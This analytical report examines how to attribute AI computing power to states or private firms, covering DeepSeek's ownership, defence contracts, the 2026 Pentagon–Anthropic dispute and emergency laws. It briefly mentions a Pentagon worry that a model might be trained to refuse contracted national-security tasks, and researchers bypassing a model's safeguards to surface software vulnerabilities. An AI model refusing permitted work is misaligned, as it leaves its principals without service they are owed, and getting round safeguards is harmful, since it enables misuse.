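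The exception is the national AI industry fund, which gets most of its money from a national chip fund. It invested about 980 million yuan and holds its shares directly. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) put its stake at about 0.28% after the first round. If it bought no more shares, the second round reduced its stake to 0.23%.

State investors reportedly supplied 27% of the second round, which is roughly consistent with the company registry. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities each have 7.7% of the second partnership. Adding China Telecom, two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC and one linked to the insurer China Life brings the total to 24.9%.

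Tracing the state's stake after the second round gives:

| Route | Stake in DeepSeek | State's cash flow | State's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-round partnership | 17.27% | 27% of this, or 4.7% | 0% |
| First-round partnership | About 7.0% | No state investor identified | 0% |
| National AI fund, directly | About 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| **Total** | **24.5%** | **4.9%** | **0.23%** |

The 4.9% figure could be too high or too low. China Mobile, China Telecom and Citic Securities have private shareholders too, so tracing their ownership further would lower it. Governments may also be limited partners in some of the private investment funds on the list, which would raise it.

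Company filings can help check such chains. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reported that Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, had invested in a fund with an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That matches the registry, where the investment firm Monolith has 9.7% of a first-round partnership. The partnership owned 8.52% of DeepSeek at the time, and 9.7% × 8.52% is 0.826%. Korrun's share is smaller because it owns only part of the fund.

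If DeepSeek had 100,000 H100e, counting by cash flow would attribute about 4,900 of them to the Chinese state, while counting by control would attribute none. Liang casts the votes of the 24.3% of DeepSeek that the two partnerships own, as well as those of his own shares.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites people close to the deal who said that DeepSeek vetted its investors, gave them little information and left almost no room to negotiate terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from this kind of structure. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit the registry, since investors with much bargaining power would probably have asked for votes.

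The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek is 0.23%, too small to win a vote, but a shareholders' agreement could still give the fund a veto or access to information, as the 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary did for another state investor. No such right at DeepSeek is public. The company has reportedly hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and a prospectus would be the natural place to find one. Until then, DeepSeek should be classified as private, with the note "state investors, 4.9% of cash flow, almost no votes".

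### Does state money bring direction?

Counting votes can miss other influence that investors have. A founder who hopes for another investment from a city government may listen to its officials even if the city is only a limited partner. Three studies of state investors in China help show how often state money comes with government direction, though none measures control itself.

*The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2020) used the registration records of all Chinese firms to find private owners with equity ties to the state. It counted an owner as connected if the owner had a joint venture with a state-owned firm, or with another private owner who had such a tie. The largest private owners tended to have direct ties, somewhat smaller ones indirect ties, and the smallest none. Connected private owners' share of all registered capital rose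 by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019.

Not every state tie should be treated as control. Otherwise, much of China's large private business would be classified as public, including firms whose founders' only state tie was a joint venture unrelated to AI. These ties could easily be common among large private owners because state firms prefer partners that are already large. They could also be common because a state partner helps a private owner get land, loans or permits. The study estimates that the spread of these ties may have raised private output by 4.2% a year, which fits the idea that private owners gain from them. But that estimate comes from an economic model, not from comparing otherwise identical firms, and it doesn't show who made the firms' decisions.

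*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) tested whether the private firms that manage China's venture capital and private equity funds want the state as an investor. It therefore directly concerns the split between limited and general partners. The researchers showed fund managers profiles of investors and randomly varied the investors' characteristics, including government ties. The profiles were invented, but the managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would use their answers to match them with real investors. The study also surveyed investors, and the participants on both sides together managed nearly $1 trillion.

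The average private fund manager disliked investors with government ties, and this dislike was strongest among the best-performing firms. Government-owned managers did not share it. Further survey evidence suggested that the main reason for the dislike was political interference in decisions.

Because of its random variation, this study provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect among the three. It rules out that managers disliked government investors only because those investors were smaller, less experienced or different in other ways the profiles described. It is also evidence against assuming that limited partners are always passive, since managers with experience of the market expected interference from investors who formally leave decisions to them.

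But the experiment measured what managers expected, not how often officials interfered or whether they succeeded. An official could also interfere with a fund, for example by pressing it to invest in a local factory, without ever contacting the AI firms it has invested in. The results also suggest that strong firms will avoid state money or, like DeepSeek, accept it only on their own terms. A weaker firm with the same percentage of state money may have had to concede more, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of state influence.

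*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses data on China's government and private venture capital funds to compare the AI firms that each kind of fund chose. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose firms that looked weaker beforehand, but those firms then improved relative to firms with private investors. Private funds often followed the government's lead, especially when a firm's hometown government had backed it despite weak early signs.

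The improvement could have several causes. The money may have worked as a subsidy for firms that private investors had neglected, or local officials may have known more about nearby firms than distant investors did. A government investment may also have signalled to private funds that more official support was coming. Government direction is another possible cause, but a firm can grow for any of the other reasons while its founders make every important decision. To isolate the effect of government direction, researchers would need to compare what similar firms did after a state investor arrived, such as which customers they took on or which products they dropped.

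The studies therefore support recording more than the percentage of state money, including who manages it and whether the firm had other offers. They don't support moving a firm to the public column just because a state fund invested in it. SMIC's classification depends on its state shareholders' votes and directors, and counting Zhipu's or DeepSeek's models or computing power as the state's would require similar evidence.

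## Weighing defence contracts and public funding

A government can spend billions of dollars on an AI company without buying a single share. What it gets in return depends on the contract. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100e. Public money could buy four different things from it:

| What the state buys | Example | H100e to count as the state's |
|---|---|---|
| A service | Answers from a model that the company runs | None |
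| Reserved capacity | Sole use of 20,000 H100e for three years | 20,000 by user, none by owner |
| Ownership | A cluster of 20,000 H100e that the company builds and hands over | 20,000 |
| A say over the company | A right to approve its other customers and its new data centres | Up to 100,000, if the rights decide general policy |

Analysts usually have two percentages: the state's share of a company's revenue, which shows how much the company would lose if the state stopped buying, and the state's share of a project's cost, which shows how far the project relied on public money. Neither percentage gives the state a right to decide anything, so analysts also have to check what rights the contract grants.

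### The state's share of revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for defence work. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that they run for two years, so each is worth at most $100 million a year on average.

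Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at nearly $47 billion in May 2026. xAI's revenue for 2025 was $3.2 billion. The table compares the contracts with these figures and with older ones for OpenAI and for Google's parent company, Alphabet:

| Company | Revenue | $100 million a year | All $200 million in one year |
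|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $47 billion (annualised, May 2026) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualised, June 2025) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Google | $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| xAI | $3.2 billion (2025) | 3.1% | 6.3% |

OpenAI and Alphabet have grown since those dates, so their current percentages are lower. The percentages are also maximums, because a ceiling limits what the Pentagon may spend without committing it to spend that much.

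The date of the revenue figure can matter more than the size of the contract. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown 47-fold since early 2025, which implies revenue of about $1 billion a year in early 2025. A contract worth $100 million a year would have been 10% of revenue then, but only 0.2% by May 2026. An analyst who divided a new contract by old revenue could greatly exaggerate a fast-growing company's dependence on the state.

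A later contract would have to be far larger to change the result for Anthropic. To supply 10% of $47 billion, it would have to be worth $4.7 billion a year, 47 times the annual average under the 2025 ceiling.

Some defence contracts are much larger. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Government customers, some of them foreign, provided 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024. But Palantir's three founders have special shares that give them nearly half the votes, and commercial customers provided the other 45% of its revenue. Under the national-accounts test for a dominant customer, that much private business would normally indicate that Palantir makes its own decisions.

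#### Indirect sales

Counting only direct contracts also misses what a government buys through other companies. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national-security work, mainly through Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors have built Claude into products they sell to the government.

The revenue at risk from losing government ties could be far larger than the direct Pentagon contract. In a 2026 lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that a ban on dealing with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its revenue for the year by "multiple billions of dollars". A $3 billion loss would be about 6% of $47 billion, or 30 times the yearly average under the contract.

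But not all of that $3 billion would be public spending. A defence contractor might use Claude to write software for a civilian airline, and the proposed ban would have stopped that too. The classification should therefore list the state's purchases separately from the revenue the state could threaten.

### The state's share of a project's cost

Cost share works better than revenue share for a single data centre, because it shows whether the site would probably exist without public money. For example, public money would cover about a third of the capital cost of the planned EU gigafactories, which puts them above Pilz and colleagues' 25% threshold. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) put the fund for the five sites at €20 billion, so an equal split would give each site €4 billion towards a cost of about €12 billion.

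Whether a site passes the threshold depends on which costs the analyst includes. Suppose electricity, staff and repairs cost €1 billion a year for five years, and customers cover these costs. The public contribution would then be €4 billion out of €17 billion, or 23.5%, and the same site would count as private.

The result also depends on whose money the analyst adds together. If the EU and the host country each paid 17% of a site's capital cost, neither would reach the threshold alone, although together they would pay 34%. National accountants combine public bodies when they test for control, and a funding test should do the same. Public loans and guarantees should be listed separately, since a company has to repay a loan and the government may never have to pay out on a guarantee.

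The one-third share comes from a plan the EU published in April 2025, before it had chosen the sites. A final classification should use each site's signed funding agreement, because a modest change in the grant or the building cost could move the share across the threshold.

Even a precise cost share doesn't show who will use the chips. Sieker compared two ways to run a gigafactory:

- An anchor customer, usually a leading AI laboratory, could rent most of the capacity.
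- Many companies, start-ups and universities could each rent a smaller amount.

Sieker thought the first was unlikely because Europe had only one leading laboratory, the French company Mistral. The public share of the cost would be the same either way. But if Mistral rented all 100,000 H100e at one site, classifying the site by its users would make it entirely private, while a site shared with universities would be partly public if universities count as public.

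If the grant's conditions reserved 30% of the site for public researchers, a count by user should record 30,000 H100e as public for as long as the reservation lasted. If the researchers could only buy computing time at the normal price, the grant would reserve none for them, and the company could sell all of it to other customers.

A gigafactory is therefore best recorded as "one-third publicly funded", followed by its owner, its operator and any reserved capacity. The 25% threshold is a reasonable way to flag projects that need closer examination, but a poor way to decide who controls 100,000 H100e.

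### State-owned machines that contractors run

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has almost the opposite arrangement. The US Department of Energy owns the laboratory and its supercomputers, including Frontier, one of the fastest in the world. A private contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the site and employs its staff. The University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, jointly own UT-Battelle.

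All of Frontier's computing power belongs in the public column, even though its operator, UT-Battelle, is private. The government owns the machine and pays UT-Battelle to manage it. UT-Battelle can't sell the machine, or fill it with paying customers and keep the profits. The department sets the laboratory's missions and can give the management contract to another organisation when it ends.

The staff are harder to classify. If the department replaced UT-Battelle, most of them would probably stay and work for the new contractor, but they could leave for a private laboratory. A count of skilled staff should list them as contractor employees at a public facility. Combining them with civil servants would hide that the government depends on another organisation to employ them.

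The same reasoning helps with the Abu Dhabi cloud that a government department owns and Oracle operates. If the department decides who may use the cloud and can replace Oracle, the cloud resembles Oak Ridge. If only Oracle can run it, or if the contract lets Oracle choose the customers, ownership gives the department much less. An analyst should look for four terms in any operating contract:

- who decides which users get access;
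- who can replace the operator, and how quickly;
- who receives the income from unused capacity;
- who keeps the software and data when the contract ends.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The rights in a contract matter most when the two sides disagree, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did publicly in 2026 over which military uses of Claude their agreement should allow. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

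US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision to fire. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and did not at the time treat these limits as a security problem.

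#### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

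Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law didn't address new kinds of surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's limits unacceptable.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

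Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", whether or not it involved military work.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for national-security systems. That morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

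#### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws against it. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

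Judge Lin also rejected the technical case for the designation. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then relied on a different concern, that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model before delivery.

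The court in Washington was more sympathetic to that concern. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, while it heard the case. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

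The rulings concern different laws, so one doesn't automatically cancel the other. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from the company. Two weeks after her ruling, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the Pentagon's plans to replace Claude in its classified work.

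On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, so the September ruling should be treated as current law, but not as settled law.

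### Could the Pentagon direct Anthropic?

The evidence that the state did not control Anthropic is strong. The defence secretary personally made a demand, set a deadline and threatened two penalties, and Anthropic still refused. If the Pentagon had controlled Anthropic, it could have ordered the change or replaced the managers who opposed it. The refusal is better evidence than the 0.2% revenue share because it shows what happened when the customer and the company disagreed.

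If Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon would have gained a broader service. But the agreement wouldn't have let officials choose Anthropic's other customers, decide which models the company trained next or take over its computing power. A contract with such a term therefore doesn't show that the state controls the supplier.

The opposing argument is that a supplier isn't fully independent if the state can punish it severely for saying no. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

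The actual loss is uncertain. The Washington court noted in April that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that some evidence suggested Anthropic had gained from refusing (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had risen to second place in an app store. Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly that spring, but Judge Lin had already blocked the measures, so this growth doesn't show what would have happened under full enforcement.

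The size of the penalty also came mostly from the government's legal powers, not from its position as a customer. An ordinary customer that dislikes a contract can stop buying, but it can't order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. Judge Lin made the same distinction when she held that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power". The government could have tried the same ban against a laboratory that had never sold it anything, although a supply-chain designation would have been harder to justify.

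The penalties are therefore evidence of state influence over Anthropic, but not that the $200 million contract gave the state control. A count of AI capability should record this influence in a separate note, along with the limits the courts have set so far. If the full appeals court reversed the September ruling, the note should describe the influence as weaker, because the Pentagon would have lost its remaining legal basis for the designation.

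#### Influence on other suppliers

The dispute could affect companies that never went to court. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the September ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

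These warnings are plausible, but they come from people who wanted the court to change its decision. Better evidence would be a supplier that dropped a restriction because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The timing doesn't show that the threat persuaded OpenAI, which may have wanted the business or accepted the terms anyway.

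Revenue share helps predict which suppliers could afford to refuse the government's demands. Suppose two companies each have $1 billion of annual revenue, and one earns $2 million from the Pentagon while the other earns $600 million. The first could lose the contract with little effect, but the second might have to dismiss half its staff. Even if both have the same formal rights, an analyst should be slower to assume that the second makes its own decisions.

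The Pentagon's defenders think the main danger is that suppliers have too much power. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty if a company that provides essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. This concern is reasonable for a military planner, who needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work.

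But Anthropic had less power than a veto implies, because its prohibitions existed only in the contract. It couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. It could still train a model to be more likely to refuse some tasks, so the concern about future models is more serious than the claim about a remote shutdown.

#### Who held the deployed model?

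Once the Pentagon or its contractor had a working copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic couldn't switch that copy off. The Pentagon therefore had practical control of an existing model even though it didn't own Anthropic. A count of trained models by user should include that copy as available to the state. The chips that ran it need a separate entry because some may have belonged to a cloud company.

The Pentagon's control didn't extend to the next model. Claude Gov couldn't change after deployment, so any improvement required Anthropic to train and deliver a new model. A deployed copy could also lose much of its value within months as competitors released stronger models. Access to one version is worth much less than the ability to produce its successors, which Anthropic retained through its staff and computing power.

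The government's behaviour suggests that it knew this. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The government could punish Anthropic, but it also wanted a model that only Anthropic could supply.

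Anthropic should be classified as private, with the note "defence supplier; refused Pentagon terms in 2026; barred from defence work, rehearing requested". In a count based on control, none of its computing power belongs in the public total, but a count by user should still include any capacity that a government has reserved by contract. If the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, the order would belong under crisis command, and the analyst would need to record whether it covered only one service or also the company's chips and staff.

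## Counting legal powers to command a firm in a crisis

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but most governments have laws that let them give orders to firms they neither own nor fund. An analyst can work out how much AI capability such a law puts within a government's reach by asking five questions:

1. Does the law reach the asset, whether that is chips, data centres, model weights or staff?
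2. Who can invoke it, and under what conditions?
3. How quickly would an order take effect?
4. What compensation must the government pay, and can a court stop it?
5. Could the government run what it took?

The answers can differ between parts of the same firm. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100e, 60,000 at home and 40,000 abroad, and the law lets its home government requisition machines on its own territory. That law covers only the 60,000 at home, and the government would get little from them if the engineers who run them resigned. The country that hosts the other 40,000 may have an emergency law too. An analyst who credited the whole firm to its home government and the foreign site to its host would count 40,000 H100e twice.

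### American priority orders

The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president need only consider such an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

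A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers, even if that means breaking promises to them. The Act generally protects the company from those customers' claims for damages, and the government pays for what it uses. If a cloud company rents out all of its 100,000 H100e and the government orders 30,000, the company keeps its machines and staff and can go on renting out the other 70,000. The deadline for accepting or rejecting an order is normally measured in working days, and in some emergencies in hours.

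Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Congress has since moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August text for a stopgap spending law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves it again to December 11. President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

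During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place priority orders under umbrella contracts that already have a priority rating. An analyst who checked the law in October 2025 would therefore have found that the government lacked its main power over most AI companies. The power returned within weeks, and no chips had changed owners, so any entry for crisis command needs a date.

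A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would renew the Act until 2031 but also narrow it. Under the bill, the president could issue priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would rule out using the Act in an ordinary contract dispute, but the limit may be weak because presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies. Draft text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also limit control of the civilian market for a material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

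### Can the Act compel access to a model, or its training?

The government could most easily use the Act to get access to a model that a company already sells. The Act covers services, and answering requests with a model is a service. If demand exceeded the company's computing power, officials could use a priority order to get their requests answered first.

The terms of that access are less certain. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item, or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI laboratory could argue that its limits on military use are regular terms. The government could reply that those limits are unlike a price or a payment date, and that the president's separate power to allocate services includes the power to set conditions.

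Compelling a laboratory to train a new model, or to retrain one without its safeguards, would be harder still. The laboratory could say that it doesn't supply such a product, and could object on free-speech grounds to being made to write it. The government's best precedent is probably from March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the case doesn't show that the Act can force an unwilling company to create something new.

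Keeping staff is another obstacle, since the Act's priority power doesn't cover employment contracts. The government could order a laboratory to deliver a model, but it couldn't use the Act to stop the researchers from leaving.

An order to hand over model weights would raise similar problems, because leading laboratories mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act only to make developers report on their largest training runs. Such reports help officials decide which company to command, but they don't give the government a model to run. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

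No court has decided whether the Act can compel training or unrestricted access. The most defensible entry for an American laboratory is that a priority order can cover its existing services but may not cover its ability to produce the next model.

### Seizure and *Youngstown*

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over a data centre today would need another law.

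During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Truman hadn't used the requisition power then in the Defense Production Act because his government considered its procedures too slow. In 1947, Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

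Courts now cite Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion more than any other part of the decision. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized data centres by executive order alone would have a weak legal case, because Congress once granted a power of this kind and then let it lapse.

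Some American seizure laws remain in force. Under the Selective Service laws, the president can place orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take over a plant, mine or other facility if its operator refuses to fill the order. A chip factory fits that description much better than an AI laboratory does. If the government takes private property for public use, the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation.

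*Youngstown* also shows how much a government can do before it loses in court. Truman ordered the seizure on April 8, and the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, so the government held the mills for most of eight weeks. It could run them because the steel companies' presidents stayed on as its operating managers. In an AI crisis, eight weeks of computing power could matter a great deal, even if a court later ended the seizure.

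### China's mobilization and intelligence laws

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 contains the requisition power that the American Act no longer has. If the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of its national legislature can decide on a full or partial mobilization. When the threat is direct and urgent, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which lead the government and the armed forces, can take mobilization measures at once and report to the legislature.

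If state reserves fall short after mobilization, the government can requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use. The exemptions mainly cover household necessities and the essentials of places such as orphanages and care homes, so a privately owned data centre wouldn't be exempt. The government must return what it can and compensate owners for direct losses.

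The table compares this law with the American Act while the latter is in force:

| Asset | US Defense Production Act | China's mobilization law, once in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Priority orders for their output | Requisition |
| Data centres | Priority orders for computing services; allocation of capacity | Requisition |
| Model weights | Disputed | Unclear, since the law describes physical resources |
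| Staff | No priority power over employment contracts | Men aged 18–60 and women aged 18–55 may owe defence service |

The Chinese law is broader, but it depends on mobilization for a threat to national security, whereas an American president can issue a priority order in peacetime. An analyst comparing what each government could order in normal times might find the American power more useful.

Commentators more often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". How much this adds is disputed. In a 2018 declaration to US regulators supporting the telecoms company Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun said that Chinese law doesn't authorise officials to make companies plant spyware in their equipment. On this narrow reading, Article 7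 states a general duty, and officials need a specific legal power for any particular demand.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether a company could refuse an official demand and have a court back its refusal. Other articles give the duty some force. They let intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings when they urgently need them, and allow the detention of people who obstruct their work.

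Clarke's argument is more convincing about practical power, because a Chinese company has no independent court that could block a security agency, as American courts temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. But Article 7 concerns help with intelligence work, and a duty to share data with an intelligence agency doesn't give the state the power to take over 100,000 chips and choose which models to train on them. The mobilization law is better evidence for a count of computing power, and it applies to both private and state-owned firms.

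### Nexperia: an order that stopped at the border

The Dutch government's order over Nexperia shows how a law can give a government power over a company but not over its whole supply chain. Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act because he feared Nexperia's management would move technology and production out of Europe.

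The order only let the minister veto or reverse decisions about the company's assets, technology and staff, and ordinary production continued. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, after other managers asked it to intervene.

China responded on October 4 by banning exports of certain Nexperia products. The ban was powerful because Nexperia sent about 70% of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging, the last stage before sale. Nexperia's Chinese operations then told their employees to follow local managers and disregard instructions from the Netherlands. Later in October, the headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese packaging plant, saying the plant hadn't paid for them.

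Neither government could command the usual supply of finished chips, because the Dutch had legal power over Nexperia's headquarters while China had it over the packaging. Of every 100 chips the company made in Europe, the Dutch could hope to get about 30 finished without China's cooperation. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after China began allowing exports again, but the court's measures against the chief executive remained in force.

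A government that commands an AI company's headquarters may similarly have no command over the company's chips, if a foreign cloud company owns them, or over its data centre, if that is in another country. For Nexperia, the best entry is "Dutch veto, September to November 2025; no command over packaging in China". Counting all of Nexperia's production for those seven weeks as Dutch would be wrong, although the order was valid under Dutch law.

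### British Steel: a new power in one day

Britain had more success with British Steel, mainly because the asset it wanted was all in one place. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe and had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace is very difficult to restart once it cools, so the government had little time.

Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday, April 12, 2025. The Act lets ministers direct how a steel company uses its plant. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and take over the assets. Executives who disobey can go to prison for up to two years. The Act also lets ministers set up a compensation scheme.

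The government relied on the British managers and workers already at the plant to run it, and officials arranged for coking coal and iron ore to reach the site. The furnaces kept running while Jingye still owned the company.

The government had to pay for materials and wages at a plant that Jingye said was losing about £700,000 a day, and over the following months the cost reached hundreds of millions of pounds. On the day of the vote, the business secretary told Parliament that public ownership was the likely next step, but talks with Jingye continued into 2026. Under the national-accounts test, a government that directs one named company in this way could well control it. Steel from Scunthorpe therefore belonged in the public column from the date of the first binding directions, though the shares were still privately owned.

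The case also shows the risk of relying on a list of existing laws. Britain had no such power over British Steel on April 11, but had it by the end of the next day. A legislature that supports its government can create a new power faster than most companies can move their equipment, but it can't supply engineers by passing a law. Scunthorpe's workers wanted the plant to stay open, while AI researchers who objected to a takeover might be less willing to stay.

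### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government's export-control action against Anthropic took effect even faster and needed no new law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to block access to two of its models by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order didn't cover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that this was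 the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

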